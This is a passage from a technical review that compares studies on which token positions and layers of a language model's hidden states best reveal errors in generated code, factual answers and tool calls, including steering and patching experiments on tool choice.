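| 0.1% | 0.905 | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.844 |
| 5% | 0.852 | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 25% | 0.835 | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.769 |
| 50% | 0.836 | 0.736 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| 100% | 0.820 | 0.721 | 0.744 | 0.771 |

Klassert concludes that information about correctness is spread over many positions, with the most at the end. But for Qwen3-Coder, well over half of the total drop occurs between 0.1 and 5 percent from the end of the text. The program is almost or entirely finished by then, so missing code can't explain much of that drop.

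For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read a random code token scored 0.820, while one that always read the first code token scored 0.880. Probes on the first token scored higher for all four models on both benchmarks, even though a random token nearly always comes later and its state can depend on more of the program. The advantage seems to come from reading the same position in every program.

Random positions may hurt the probe because final-layer states mostly reflect the next token. States from a bracket, a variable name and a line break then differ mostly in what follows them, and a probe on random positions has to detect correctness despite these differences. At a fixed landmark, the next token is much the same from program to program. If this explanation is right, random positions should do less harm in middle layers, but the thesis did not test this.

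### Finding the faulty line

To locate errors within a program, Klassert had a second model repair each wrong program with as few changes as possible, then counted the changed lines as faulty. A probe scored every token, and each line was ranked by its highest token score. For Qwen3-Coder, the three top-ranked lines included a faulty one in 81 percent of programs known to be wrong, compared with 59 percent for a random ranking. (Random ranking does so well because the repairs changed about 42 percent of the lines.) For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 71 and 38 percent.

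A probe that read only the last code token of each line did worse, at 74 and 62 percent. So final-layer states near an error contain some information about where it is, and reading only one token per line misses part of it. For tool calls, this suggests scoring each argument token separately and keeping the highest score, since averaging the states would dilute that information.

### Different models, different best positions

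Bui, Vu and colleagues had earlier compared the same four positions in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025). Their detector, OpenIA, is a small neural network that takes one hidden state as input. They ran the comparison on three code models of about 7 billion parameters, at the first, middle and last of 32 layers. They calculated F1, which combines precision and recall, separately for correct and wrong programs, then averaged the two scores, weighted by class size.

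In the last layer, the last code token scored highest, and Klassert later found the same. On short standalone problems, scores across the four positions ranged from 0.74 to 0.78 for Magicoder and from 0.66 to 0.75 for Code Llama. Position mattered more in the first layer, where attention has had only one step to bring in context.

Bui and colleagues also compared layers. On standalone problems, layer 28 was best for Magicoder, layer 20 for DeepSeek Coder and layer 16 for Code Llama. For functions that had to fit into existing software projects, layer 28 was best for Magicoder and DeepSeek Coder, and the last layer for Code Llama. The last layer was therefore best in one of six cases, although the loss from using it was often slight. By default, OpenIA uses the last token of the answer in the last layer, which differs from the best settings in its own tests.

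Vu, Bui and colleagues, largely the same group, concluded in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (October 2025) that no fixed choice works for every model. They trained probes on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and tested them on HumanEval. The last token of the answer did best for DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder, and the last code token did best for Code Llama. The first token was fairly strong for Magicoder but the weakest position for the other two models. Scores rose with depth in Magicoder, stayed flat in DeepSeek Coder and followed no clear pattern in Code Llama.

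They therefore built AutoProbe, which takes the states at all four positions from regularly spaced layers and learns how much weight to give each one:

α(t, ℓ) = e^(w·h(t, ℓ)) / Σ e^(w·h(t′, ℓ′)), summed over all selected states

The classifier then receives a weighted combination of the states. Because the weights depend on the states, AutoProbe can weight different positions most heavily in different programs.

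On HumanEval, AutoProbe was more accurate than OpenIA for four of six models and less accurate for two. Its largest gain was for Magicoder, from 56 to 69 percent. But 73 percent of Magicoder's HumanEval programs were correct, so labeling every program "correct" would have been more accurate than either method. For the larger DeepSeek Coder, that baseline would be 79 percent accurate, compared with 71 percent for AutoProbe and 77 percent for the best single position and layer, chosen with hindsight.

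This casts doubt on some of the differences between models. Always answering "correct" for DeepSeek Coder would give a weighted F1 of about 0.70, and the best single state scored 0.72. The curve across its layers may be flat only because its probes labeled almost everything "correct".

Vu and colleagues also compared ways to choose and combine states, using CodeGemma on MBPP. The four landmarks gave an F1 of 0.76, all tokens about 0.70, and one random interior token about 0.60. The random-token result matches Klassert's for random positions. Joining, adding and averaging the weighted states all gave 0.76, while taking the maximum gave 0.79. The test set had only about 50 problems, so the 0.03 difference could easily be chance.

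### Why the studies disagree

In the final layer, the last code token does best or nearly best in both Klassert's results and those for OpenIA. The exceptions come mainly from the test in which Vu and colleagues trained on one benchmark and tested on another. A change of benchmark can push all of a probe's scores up or down together. Such a shift doesn't affect AUROC, but it can lower F1, which depends on a fixed threshold that may no longer fit. A position can therefore look poor on F1 even if its probe still ranks programs well.

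The last token of the answer also varies with how a model finishes, since many models explain their code after writing it. In an example from Vu and colleagues, three models wrote almost the same wrong function. Code Llama's answer ended by noting that additional checks might be needed to make sure the function "works correctly", while the other two ended by saying that the function returns `False`. OpenIA, which reads that last token, caught the error only for Code Llama. The closing remark may have helped, but one example isn't enough to establish that.

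The models also differ, since Klassert used models from 2025 and the earlier studies used older, mostly smaller ones. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so any ranking of positions for a single model is uncertain. The disagreement about layers is harder to dismiss, because Klassert tested only the final layer and so has no evidence against a middle one.

### From programs to tool calls

The code results support reading a tool call's hidden state at a fixed point near its end, and they give little reason to expect a gain from adding a state at the start. The second conclusion is less certain for tool calls, because the first token of a Python program is often `import` or `def`, which reveals almost nothing about the solution, while the first sub-token of a function name can show which tool the model chose. If many errors are wrong tools, the function-name state could therefore add useful information.

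Length also changes the comparison. The LiveCodeBench programs from Qwen3-Coder averaged about 130 tokens, excluding spaces and comments, while the currency call has 18. In a short call, averaging over the arguments dilutes a single wrong token less. There is also less text to summarise at the closing delimiter, which should make summarising easier.

Two correct programs for the same problem may have little in common, because they can use different algorithms, variable names and statement orders. In a tool call, the schema fixes most of the tokens, so two correct currency calls are nearly identical, and whether a call is right may depend on one value that the model has to match with the request. BigCodeBench is closer to tool calling than LiveCodeBench is, because its programs must call the right library functions with the right arguments, and the probes were weakest on it. Probes on tool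 calls have scored far higher than the probes did on BigCodeBench, so the BigCodeBench scores are not an upper limit for tool calls, but the strong LiveCodeBench scores are not a reliable prediction for them either.

Tests accept any program that produces the right outputs, but they can miss bugs, so they label some wrong programs as correct. Comparing a tool call with a single reference call has the opposite problem, because it rejects some correct calls. A probe can learn from the request and the schema which calls tend to be rejected. That would raise its scores at the function name, the arguments and the closing delimiter, and make the three positions look more similar than they are.

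## Free-text answers: the signal peaks at the answer tokens

The most detailed map of where an error signal lies comes from free-text answers, with a probe for every layer at every position. Earlier, Azaria and Mitchell probed only the last token of a statement, at five layers. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", on six topics and had the model read them. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

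For OPT-6.7B, which has 32 layers, the probe's accuracy was 71.0 percent at layer 20, 65.2 percent at layer 16 and 64.5 percent at the final layer, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The drop from layer 20 to the final layer varied by topic. Accuracy fell from 73 to 57 percent for statements about inventions, but was about equal at the two layers for statements about animals.

In a sentence like the one about Oranjestad, the last token is either the end of the answer or the full stop right after it, so the results can't show whether a probe should read the end of the text or the answer. These are different positions when a model keeps writing after it has answered, as chat models usually do.

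### Finding the answer in a longer text

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, separated the two positions. They define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model writes afterwards. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford".

Orgad and colleagues can't apply this definition by hand to thousands of answers, so they use it only for checking and locate the tokens by other means. If a task has a fixed set of possible answers, simple rules find the one the model gave. For an open question, a program first searches the model's response for the reference answer. If it isn't there, Mistral-7B-Instruct tries up to five times to copy the short answer from the response, word for word. If every attempt fails, they drop the question.

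For open questions, this procedure marks correct answers with a string search and wrong ones with a language model. The marked text may end in slightly different places in the two groups, and a probe could use that difference to tell them apart. Tool calls avoid this problem because a parser can find the argument values the same way whether they are right or wrong.

### Every layer and every position

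Orgad and colleagues tested the base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, including trivia, maths word problems, film roles, the sentiment of reviews and sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. The models could answer at any length. The probe, a logistic regression, read the output of the second step in each layer instead of the full hidden state. This choice made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

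The AUROC was high right after the prompt, before the model had written anything. It fell as the answer began, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again towards the end of the text, but not as high. Middle to later layers usually gave the highest AUROC. Orgad and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all combinations of model and dataset. The next table gives the AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the best layer chosen separately for each position. Winobias is the pronoun dataset, and the last column is a plain average over all ten datasets.

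| Position | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Token after the exact answer | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Second-to-last token of the text | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Last token of the text | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Across the four models and ten datasets, the answer token beat the last token of the text in 38 of 40 cases, and its average lead in each model was between 0.08 and 0.10. But the lead varies a great deal from case to case. For the base version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the answer token scored 0.84 and the last token 0.83.

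Readings at the end of the text are also unstable. For base Mistral-7B on Winobias, the last token scored 0.65 and the one before it 0.84. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) attributes such problems to noise at the end of a sequence, when a model drifts off topic or repeats itself. The paper proposes reading the last token of the first sentence instead, where models often give their answer. This problem hardly affects a closing delimiter, because a tool call ends when it is complete.

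In prose answers of several tokens, the probe did better at the last token, where the model had processed the whole answer, than at the first token or the token before the answer. The counterpart in a tool call would be the last sub-token of a value or the quotation mark after it, not the `="` before it, even though the final-layer state at `="` selects `EUR`.

### The question and the answer

The probe already scores 0.76 at the end of the question, so much of what it detects on TriviaQA is available before the answer exists. As with code, a probe applied at that point can identify hard questions but can't be used to evaluate a particular answer.

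*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues for reading the last prompt position anyway. Once a model has written part of an answer, that text becomes its input, so later states mix the model's knowledge with the answer it has begun. That is a good reason to avoid later positions when studying a model's knowledge. But an error detector is used to check the text the model actually wrote, so the states it reads need to reflect that text.

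Orgad and colleagues also ran a test in which the probe can't benefit from detecting how hard a question is. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe at the answer token to pick the one most likely to be correct. The table compares the accuracy of these picks with that of picking at random and of picking the most frequent answer.

| Model | TriviaQA: random | TriviaQA: most frequent | TriviaQA: probe | Math: random | Math: most frequent | Math: probe |
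|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 65% | 62% | 36% | 49% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64% | 67% | 71% | 52% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 68% | 68% | 47% | 62% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 67% | 71% | 73% | 87% | 91% | 91% |

The probe beat a random choice in all eight comparisons, so the state at the answer token contains information about the particular answer. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked "Blaenavon". On TriviaQA, the probe did only slightly better than choosing the most frequent answer, which needs no probe, and for base Mistral-7B it did worse. Orgad and colleagues ran this test only at the answer token, so it doesn't show how well a probe at the last token of the text would have done.

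### Output probabilities at the answer

Detectors that use only output probabilities also improve when they are restricted to the answer tokens. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the lowest token probability had an AUROC of 0.59 over the whole text and 0.74 within the exact answer. A long response contains many harmless choices of wording, any of which can produce the lowest probability. For the base model, the lowest probability within the answer had an AUROC of 0.85, slightly above the best probe.

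In tool calls, Ye and colleagues gained only 0.02 from a similar selection of tokens, probably because tokens fixed by the schema already add almost nothing to a sum of negative log-probabilities. An average of hidden states, however, gives a comma the same weight as a currency code.

### Transfer between tasks

Probes that work well on one task may fail on another, even if the signal peaks at the answer tokens in both. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. They chose the position and layer that worked best for the test dataset, which favours transfer, and they scored each result as

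max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

This measure counts a reversed signal as a success, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 gets 0.7. Most results were above 0.5, but the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens usually did about as well without any training. Little transfer remained after that baseline's AUROC was subtracted.

Probes did carry over between tasks that need similar skills: among the three datasets that ask for remembered facts, and among the three that test common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of truthfulness, each tied to a skill. The probes may instead have learned which questions in a dataset tend to go wrong, which would also fail on a different dataset. The two explanations are hard to distinguish with these results.

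The drop that Yeats and colleagues found between Glaive and BFCL is more discouraging for tool calls, since both datasets involve the same task. A probe trained on trivia answers would be a poor starting point for detecting wrong arguments. The free-text results can help us choose where to read the hidden states, but the probe would need training on tool calls.

### The objection to the last token

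Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, dispute the assumption behind most probes of factual statements that the signal can be read at the final token. The sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia." makes no claim that could be true or false until "Latvia". A probe on the full stop works only if the model carries the signal forward from that word, which is not guaranteed.

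They propose multiple-instance learning, a method for training data in which only groups of items have labels. Here, the group is a statement and the items are its tokens. A label such as "true" means that at least one token carries the signal, without specifying which. Their method, sAwMIL, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier that must give every token of a negative statement a low score, while a positive statement of n tokens only needs an average score of at least (2 − n)/n. This is the average when one token scores +1 and all the others score −1. For ten tokens, it is −0.8.
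2. Use this classifier to score the tokens of the positive statements. Label a token positive if its score is high and it belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia.", and label all other tokens negative.
3. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the individual tokens with their new labels.

They train one such probe for true statements, one for false statements and one for statements that are neither, such as a claim about a city with an invented name. They then combine the three scores into probabilities.

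Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. sAwMIL beat a linear classifier trained on the last token in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. But for this comparison they used the linear classifier's highest score over all tokens in a statement, most of which were at positions it was not trained on. When applied only to the last token, the linear classifier did about as well as sAwMIL on statements from the dataset it was trained on.

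These results are therefore weak evidence that the last token loses the signal. The word that completes the claim comes right before the full stop, so the signal also has little chance to fade by the last token. And sAwMIL's second step can only choose among tokens that a researcher has marked as completing the claim, which makes the right ones easier to find.

The results do support a warning against mixing token positions. In one example, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put a false statement inside a longer text. A different last-token probe, which scores statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true), gave 0.39 at the full stop and 0.95 at the question mark that ended the text. A probe for tool calls could fail in the same way if it were trained on a plain `)` and then applied to a token that combines a quotation mark with a bracket.

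Transfer was better here than in the tests by Orgad and colleagues. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. sAwMIL scored 0.87 on the word-meanings dataset when trained on it, and the same training gave 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines. But all three datasets consist of short statements that link two things, and the invented names in the "neither" class may be easy to recognise in any of them.

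### Learning which tokens to read

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, apply multiple-instance learning to answers that the model writes itself, and nobody marks the important tokens. Their detector, HaMI, is a small neural network that scores every token. It keeps the k highest scores, with

k = ⌊0.1 × number of tokens⌋ + 1

and averages them into a score for the answer. Training pushes this average up for wrong answers and down for correct ones. A second term in the loss discourages large jumps between neighbouring tokens. An answer of 10 tokens has k = 2, and so would the 18 tokens of the currency call.

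They compared the learned selection with three fixed positions on two sets of factual questions. These are the AUROCs.

| Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | Mistral Nemo 12B, TriviaQA | Mistral Nemo 12B, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.849 | 0.774 | 0.844 | 0.799 |
| Second-to-last token | 0.878 | 0.778 | 0.849 | 0.807 |
| Last token | 0.890 | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.825 |
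| Learned selection | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.903 | 0.837 |

Learned selection had the highest AUROC every time, but it beat the last token by only 0.007 to 0.030, and with about 400 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. Niu and colleagues report that their method becomes more useful as answers get longer. Average answer length ranged only from 10 to 17.5 tokens, though, and within that range the lead over the last token doesn't grow steadily with length.

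The figures in this table also reflect agreement among several sampled answers. Niu and colleagues multiply each hidden state by a factor that grows with this agreement. Without the factor, learned selection scored 0.854 instead of 0.897 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. Agreement thus added more than the choice of tokens did, and measuring it requires running the model several times.

Niu and colleagues also retrained Azaria and Mitchell's last-token probe on the same questions, which allows a comparison without this extra information. Learned token selection beat the probe in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, typically by about 0.015. The two largest gains, 0.093 and 0.065, both came from Llama 3.3 70B. The classifiers differ in other ways too, so token selection may not account for the whole gain. For Llama-3.1-8B, HaMI worked best between layers 12 and 16 of 32, again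 well below the final layer.

*What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) includes, among its five ways to choose tokens, a simpler rule that flags the whole answer if the probe flags any token in it. Each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If the probe wrongly flagged 2 percent of correct tokens, independently of each other, the rule would flag 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25 percent, of correct calls with 14 argument tokens. Training on the highest scores, as HaMI does, reduces this problem because it penalises high scores anywhere in a correct answer.

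### Argument values as answer tokens

The values in a tool call are the closest counterpart to exact answer tokens. In the currency call, `250`, `EUR` and `USD` correspond to "Hartford" in the sentence about Connecticut, while the schema determines most of the text around them. If the signal in tool calls is similarly concentrated, averaging all 14 argument tokens would dilute it, and a probe should instead use the hidden state at the last token of each value.

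In the earlier example with two wrong tokens out of twenty, averaging only the two highest scores instead of the whole span would raise the AUROC from 0.83 to about 0.97 with independent noise and from 0.58 to about 0.98 with shared noise. This assumes that correct tokens of every kind get similar scores. Klassert's results for random positions in code suggest that they may not, at least in the final layer.

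The analogy is imperfect because the definition of exact answer tokens does not single out the values in a call. Changing almost any token, including a bracket or part of an argument name, would make the call wrong, but the model has a real choice only at the values. A call also usually contains several values, and one wrong value makes the whole call wrong. Multiple-instance learning suits this case because the label doesn't show which value is wrong. It would still miss an omitted argument, which leaves no wrong token in the span.

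Trivia answers also come from what the model learned in training, whereas many argument values come from the user's request. Two of Orgad and colleagues' datasets are closer to tool calls because the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. There too, probes on the answer token outperformed probes on the last token of the generated text in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.08 on average. But the answer-token probes were weaker when the model had a passage to consult, averaging 0.76 across the four models on multi-step questions, compared with 0.82 on the same kind of question without a passage.

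Results from tool calls give some reason to expect a smaller gain. Averaging over the whole call worked well for Ke and colleagues, and in Healy and colleagues' ablation it did as well as any single token. In a short call, the closing delimiter is also only a token or two from the last value, so it is near the position where the signal in prose was almost as strong as at the answer itself.

The claim that argument values are the best place to detect errors is therefore an inference from free-text answers, and no published study appears to have tested it on tool calls. Researchers could test it with existing data by training one probe on the average hidden state of the argument span and another on the last sub-token of each value, using the highest value score as the score for the call. They could then compare the two probes on the same calls. The second probe should have its largest advantage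 in long calls with one wrong value.

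## Interventions: does the model use what these positions hold?

A high AUROC shows that hidden states differ between correct and wrong calls, but not that the model uses the difference. Wu and colleagues could identify the tool a BFCL request needed with 75 percent accuracy from the final-layer states of the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has had no instruction training. Yet the model wrote the right tool name only 3 percent of the time, and supplying the start of the expected JSON didn't help. The states may not have held anything specific to tool choice, since a separate sentence encoder reached 81 percent without the tool list or the model's hidden states.

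An error detector can work even if the model doesn't use the signal it detects. But a signal that affects the model's output is less likely to be a by-product of something else, such as the topic of the request.

Researchers test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state by changing the state and observing the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy a state from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the copied state contains something that affects it. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the state. In ablation, they remove information, for instance by replacing a state with its average over many inputs. A large enough change to any state will disturb the output, so these tests need a control, such as a random vector of the same length.

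Training a model only to predict text can reward it for tracking whether that text is true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a toy one-layer transformer on data that grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. In such data, whether the earlier statements are true helps predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. Tool calls might create a similar incentive if error messages often follow wrong calls in the training data, but this experiment didn't test that.

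### Steering the choice of tool

Wu and colleagues call their average state for a tool its tool vector. With n example requests for tool a, it is

v_a = [h₁ + … + h_n] / n

where each h is the state at the last prompt token. To switch a call from tool a to tool b, they add part of the difference between the two vectors:

h ← h + α(v_b − v_a)

In the main experiment, α is 0.7. This change happens once, in the last layer, before the model writes anything. The model then generates the rest of the call as usual.

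A list of 15 tools gives 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of tools. In eight instruction-trained models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering made the model write the target tool's full name in 56 to 78 percent of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1 percent of pairs, and random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three pairs. Most targets didn't suit the request, so these figures measure control over the name, not whether the call was right.

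In an earlier conference abstract, Wu and colleagues reported 93 to 100 percent for models with at least 4 billion parameters. The newer figures are lower, probably mostly because the scoring is stricter. The same outputs would score 81 to 100 percent if they only had to match the first token of the target's name.

A last-layer edit can't switch every pair of tools, because it can't choose between the four whose names begin with `get`. Each of the 11 other tools can be reached from 14 starting points, which gives 154 pairs. A request for one of those 11 tools can also be switched to a `get` tool, but only to one of the four, which adds 11 pairs. At most 165 pairs can therefore be switched, and the eight models switched 72 to 99 percent of those.

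### The last layer and the middle layers

Steering in the last layer reveals little about how a model chooses a tool, because the final-layer state only sets the scores for the next token. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the steering vector with an output direction built from the rows of the output matrix for the first tokens of the two tool names. Adding this output direction raises the score of one name and lowers that of the other. They also tested the steering vector after removing its component along this direction.

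The next table shows how many of 210 pairs each vector switched when all the vectors had the same length. Here every tool name had a different first token.

| Model | Layer | Steering vector | Steering vector without the output direction | Output direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | middle | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | last | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | middle | 123 | 103 | 69 | 2 |
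| Qwen 3 4B | last | 188 | 2 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | middle | 63 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | last | 165 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

In the last layer, the output direction switches every pair, and the steering vector does almost nothing without it. The middle layers show the opposite pattern, so the steering vector must work there mainly by influencing later computation, not by directly raising a name's score. Wu and colleagues chose these layers after seeing where the steering vector had its largest advantage, but the advantage remained when they tested other requests.

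According to the conference abstract, the effect lies along the output direction and the rest of the vector hardly matters. The newer results support this only for the last layer.

Patching results are consistent with the middle-layer result. Wu and colleagues took two requests for different tools and added the difference between their hidden states at the last prompt token to one of the runs. At 29 layers across five models, this closed at least a fifth of the gap between the two tools' scores. Adding only the part of the difference along the steering vector had 30 to 84 percent of the full effect at those layers. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, replacing only the attention output at the last prompt token in one middle layer closed about 40 percent of the gap. Attention therefore brings much of the tool choice to this position partway through the network.

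The results so far concern the token before the function name. But when several names share their opening tokens, the model still has to choose between them after writing those tokens. Wu and colleagues put the shared tokens into the prompt and steered at the last one. Among the four `get` tools, steering in the last layer switched the chosen tool in 36, 36 and 31 of 36 trials for the three models. Steering in the middle layer switched it in 0, 13 and 12. If the tokenizer splits the names right after `get`, the steered token is at the function-name position.

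So a state at the function-name position can control which tool the model calls, as long as the choice is still open. The last-layer result may again come from raising the next token's score, and the middle-layer result fell short of Wu and colleagues' threshold of 18 out of 36.

### What happens to the arguments

After a switch, the model often writes arguments that suit the new tool. When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B to an alarm tool on the request "Convert 100 USD to EUR", it set the alarm for "10:00 AM" instead of writing an amount and two currencies. Among the successful last-layer switches on the 15-tool list, the argument names were valid for the new tool in 82 to 96 percent of calls, depending on the model.

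Writing a function's name into the prompt is enough to change the arguments, without any steering. In a separate test of 30 pairs, Wu and colleagues either steered the model to a name or wrote that name into the prompt. Steering gave 21 calls with arguments that fit the schema for Gemma 3 4B, 7 for Qwen 3 4B and 13 for Llama 3.1 8B. Writing the name gave 21, 8 and 16, respectively.

This makes a wrong tool harder to detect later in the call. A call that sets an alarm for 10:00 is well formed, and its arguments match its function name, even if the user asked for something else. A probe on the arguments or the closing delimiter can detect the error only if the hidden states there still reflect the mismatch with the user's request.

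Wu and colleagues also tried to change an argument value while keeping the tool the same. In 30 trials on Gemma 3 4B, they steered from "Tokyo" towards "Paris", and no argument value changed. But they edited only the last prompt token, not the argument's own token, and the model can still read "Tokyo" from the request when it reaches the argument. The result is therefore little evidence about whether the states at the argument affect its value.

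### An error signal before the call

The tool vectors also provide an error score. Wu and colleagues measured how similar a request's state was to each tool vector and took the gap between the two highest similarities. A small gap means two tools fit the request about equally well, and the model made more wrong calls on such requests in BFCL. The table gives AUROCs for this gap and several alternatives.

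| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls | 19 of 495 | 15 of 496 | 10 of 469 |
| Gap between tool vectors | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Gap between the log-probabilities of the two likeliest full names | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Whether at least two tools in the list have example requests | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gap between tool vectors, only in lists where at least two do | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
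| Gap from a sentence encoder, only in those lists | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

With so few errors, the AUROCs are imprecise. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from 0.65 to 0.84.

The larger problem is the third row of AUROCs, which was computed without a model. Some tools on BFCL have no example request other than the one under test, so Wu and colleagues built those tools' vectors from their descriptions instead. If only one tool in a list has example requests, its vector probably resembles a new request much more than the others do, simply because it was also built from requests. In these lists, the median gap was about four times as wide as in other lists, and the models almost never chose the wrong tool.

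For Gemma 3 4B, 18 of the 19 wrong calls came from lists with at least two such tools, but so did 240 of the 476 correct ones. A detector that flags every call from those lists has an AUROC of

½ × (1 + 18/19 − 240/476) = 0.72

This nearly matches the tool vectors' 0.75. Within the flagged lists, the tool vectors did worse than a sentence encoder that didn't use the model's hidden states. The conference abstract reported that two Gemma models made 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls at the smallest gaps as at the largest. The newer analysis shows that such a contrast can arise largely from how the researchers built the vectors.

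MetaTool, a benchmark with ten similar tools per request, is a fairer test because every tool has example requests and each model got at least 252 of 995 calls wrong. The last-layer gap at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.53 for Qwen 3 4B and 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B. A sentence encoder that compared the request with the tool descriptions scored 0.73 to 0.74. Reading a middle layer after the opening of the answer raised the AUROC to 0.80 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.83 for Qwen 3 4B but lowered it to 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and colleagues chose this variant after seeing the results. The state before a call probably contains some information about errors, but much of it may also be available from the text alone.

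The tool vectors don't help correct errors either. On BFCL, Wu and colleagues took the 10% of Gemma 3 4B's calls with the smallest gaps and replaced the chosen tool with the one whose vector was closest. This corrected one call and made 19 correct calls wrong.

On MetaTool, steering Gemma 3 4B's wrong calls towards the correct tool succeeded in 122 of 279 cases, while steering towards a random third tool succeeded in 176. The lower success rate for the correct tool might suggest that the model had not been close to choosing it. The gap could also arise because the correct tool may often resemble the wrong one, and steering works less well between similar tools.

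### Information gathered at punctuation

The best evidence that models store a summary at a closing token comes from ordinary sentences. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B two labeled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the prompt again with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. Then they copied hidden states from the true version into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

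The states that had an effect were those at the city name, at the end of the prompt, and at "Canada" and the full stop after it. The last group is the most informative here because "Canada" and the full stop are the same in both versions. Their states can differ only if attention brought in information about the city.

Marks and Tegmark then steered these states. They subtracted the average state of false statements from that of true ones, much as Wu and colleagues subtract one tool vector from another. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect of adding this difference to false statements is

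effect = (D_false, edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Suppose D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the edit raises D for false statements to 0.56. The effect is then 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones.

They built one such direction from statements about cities and their negations, and tested it on statements about Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding it to false statements had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements had the opposite effect, at 0.97. A direction from logistic regression on the same data reached only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The tool-call probes of Yeats and colleagues also use logistic regression, so they can be accurate even if the model makes little use of the directions they found.

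The model may also have been responding partly to plausibility. Marks and Tegmark built another direction from ordinary text ending in either a likely or an unlikely token, and it still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. In the Spanish statements, truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.95), so the test can't fully separate the two.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a similar summary of sentiment at commas and full stops. They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and had it predict whether one of the two felt excited or nervous about an invitation. They patched what attention reads at chosen positions and kept the attention weights fixed so that attention couldn't shift to other positions.

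Patching the phrases about parties together with their commas reduced the score difference between the right and wrong answers by 75 percent. Patching only the phrases reduced it by 38 percent, and patching only the commas, which have no sentiment of their own, reduced it by 37 percent.

Distance increased the effect of patching punctuation relative to patching the phrase. In a version with full stops after the phrases, patching a full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio was 1.15.

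The finding also holds for real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that the model classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction from its states. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent when they removed it at every token, and to 82 percent when they removed it only at the commas.

A closing delimiter could play a similar role in a tool call. The tool's result separates the call from the model's next message, and the effect of distance suggests that a summary at the delimiter would be useful. But models don't always store summaries at punctuation. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found the pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words. Their prompt also asked the model to judge the statement, whereas an agent usually isn't asked to judge a tool call after making it.

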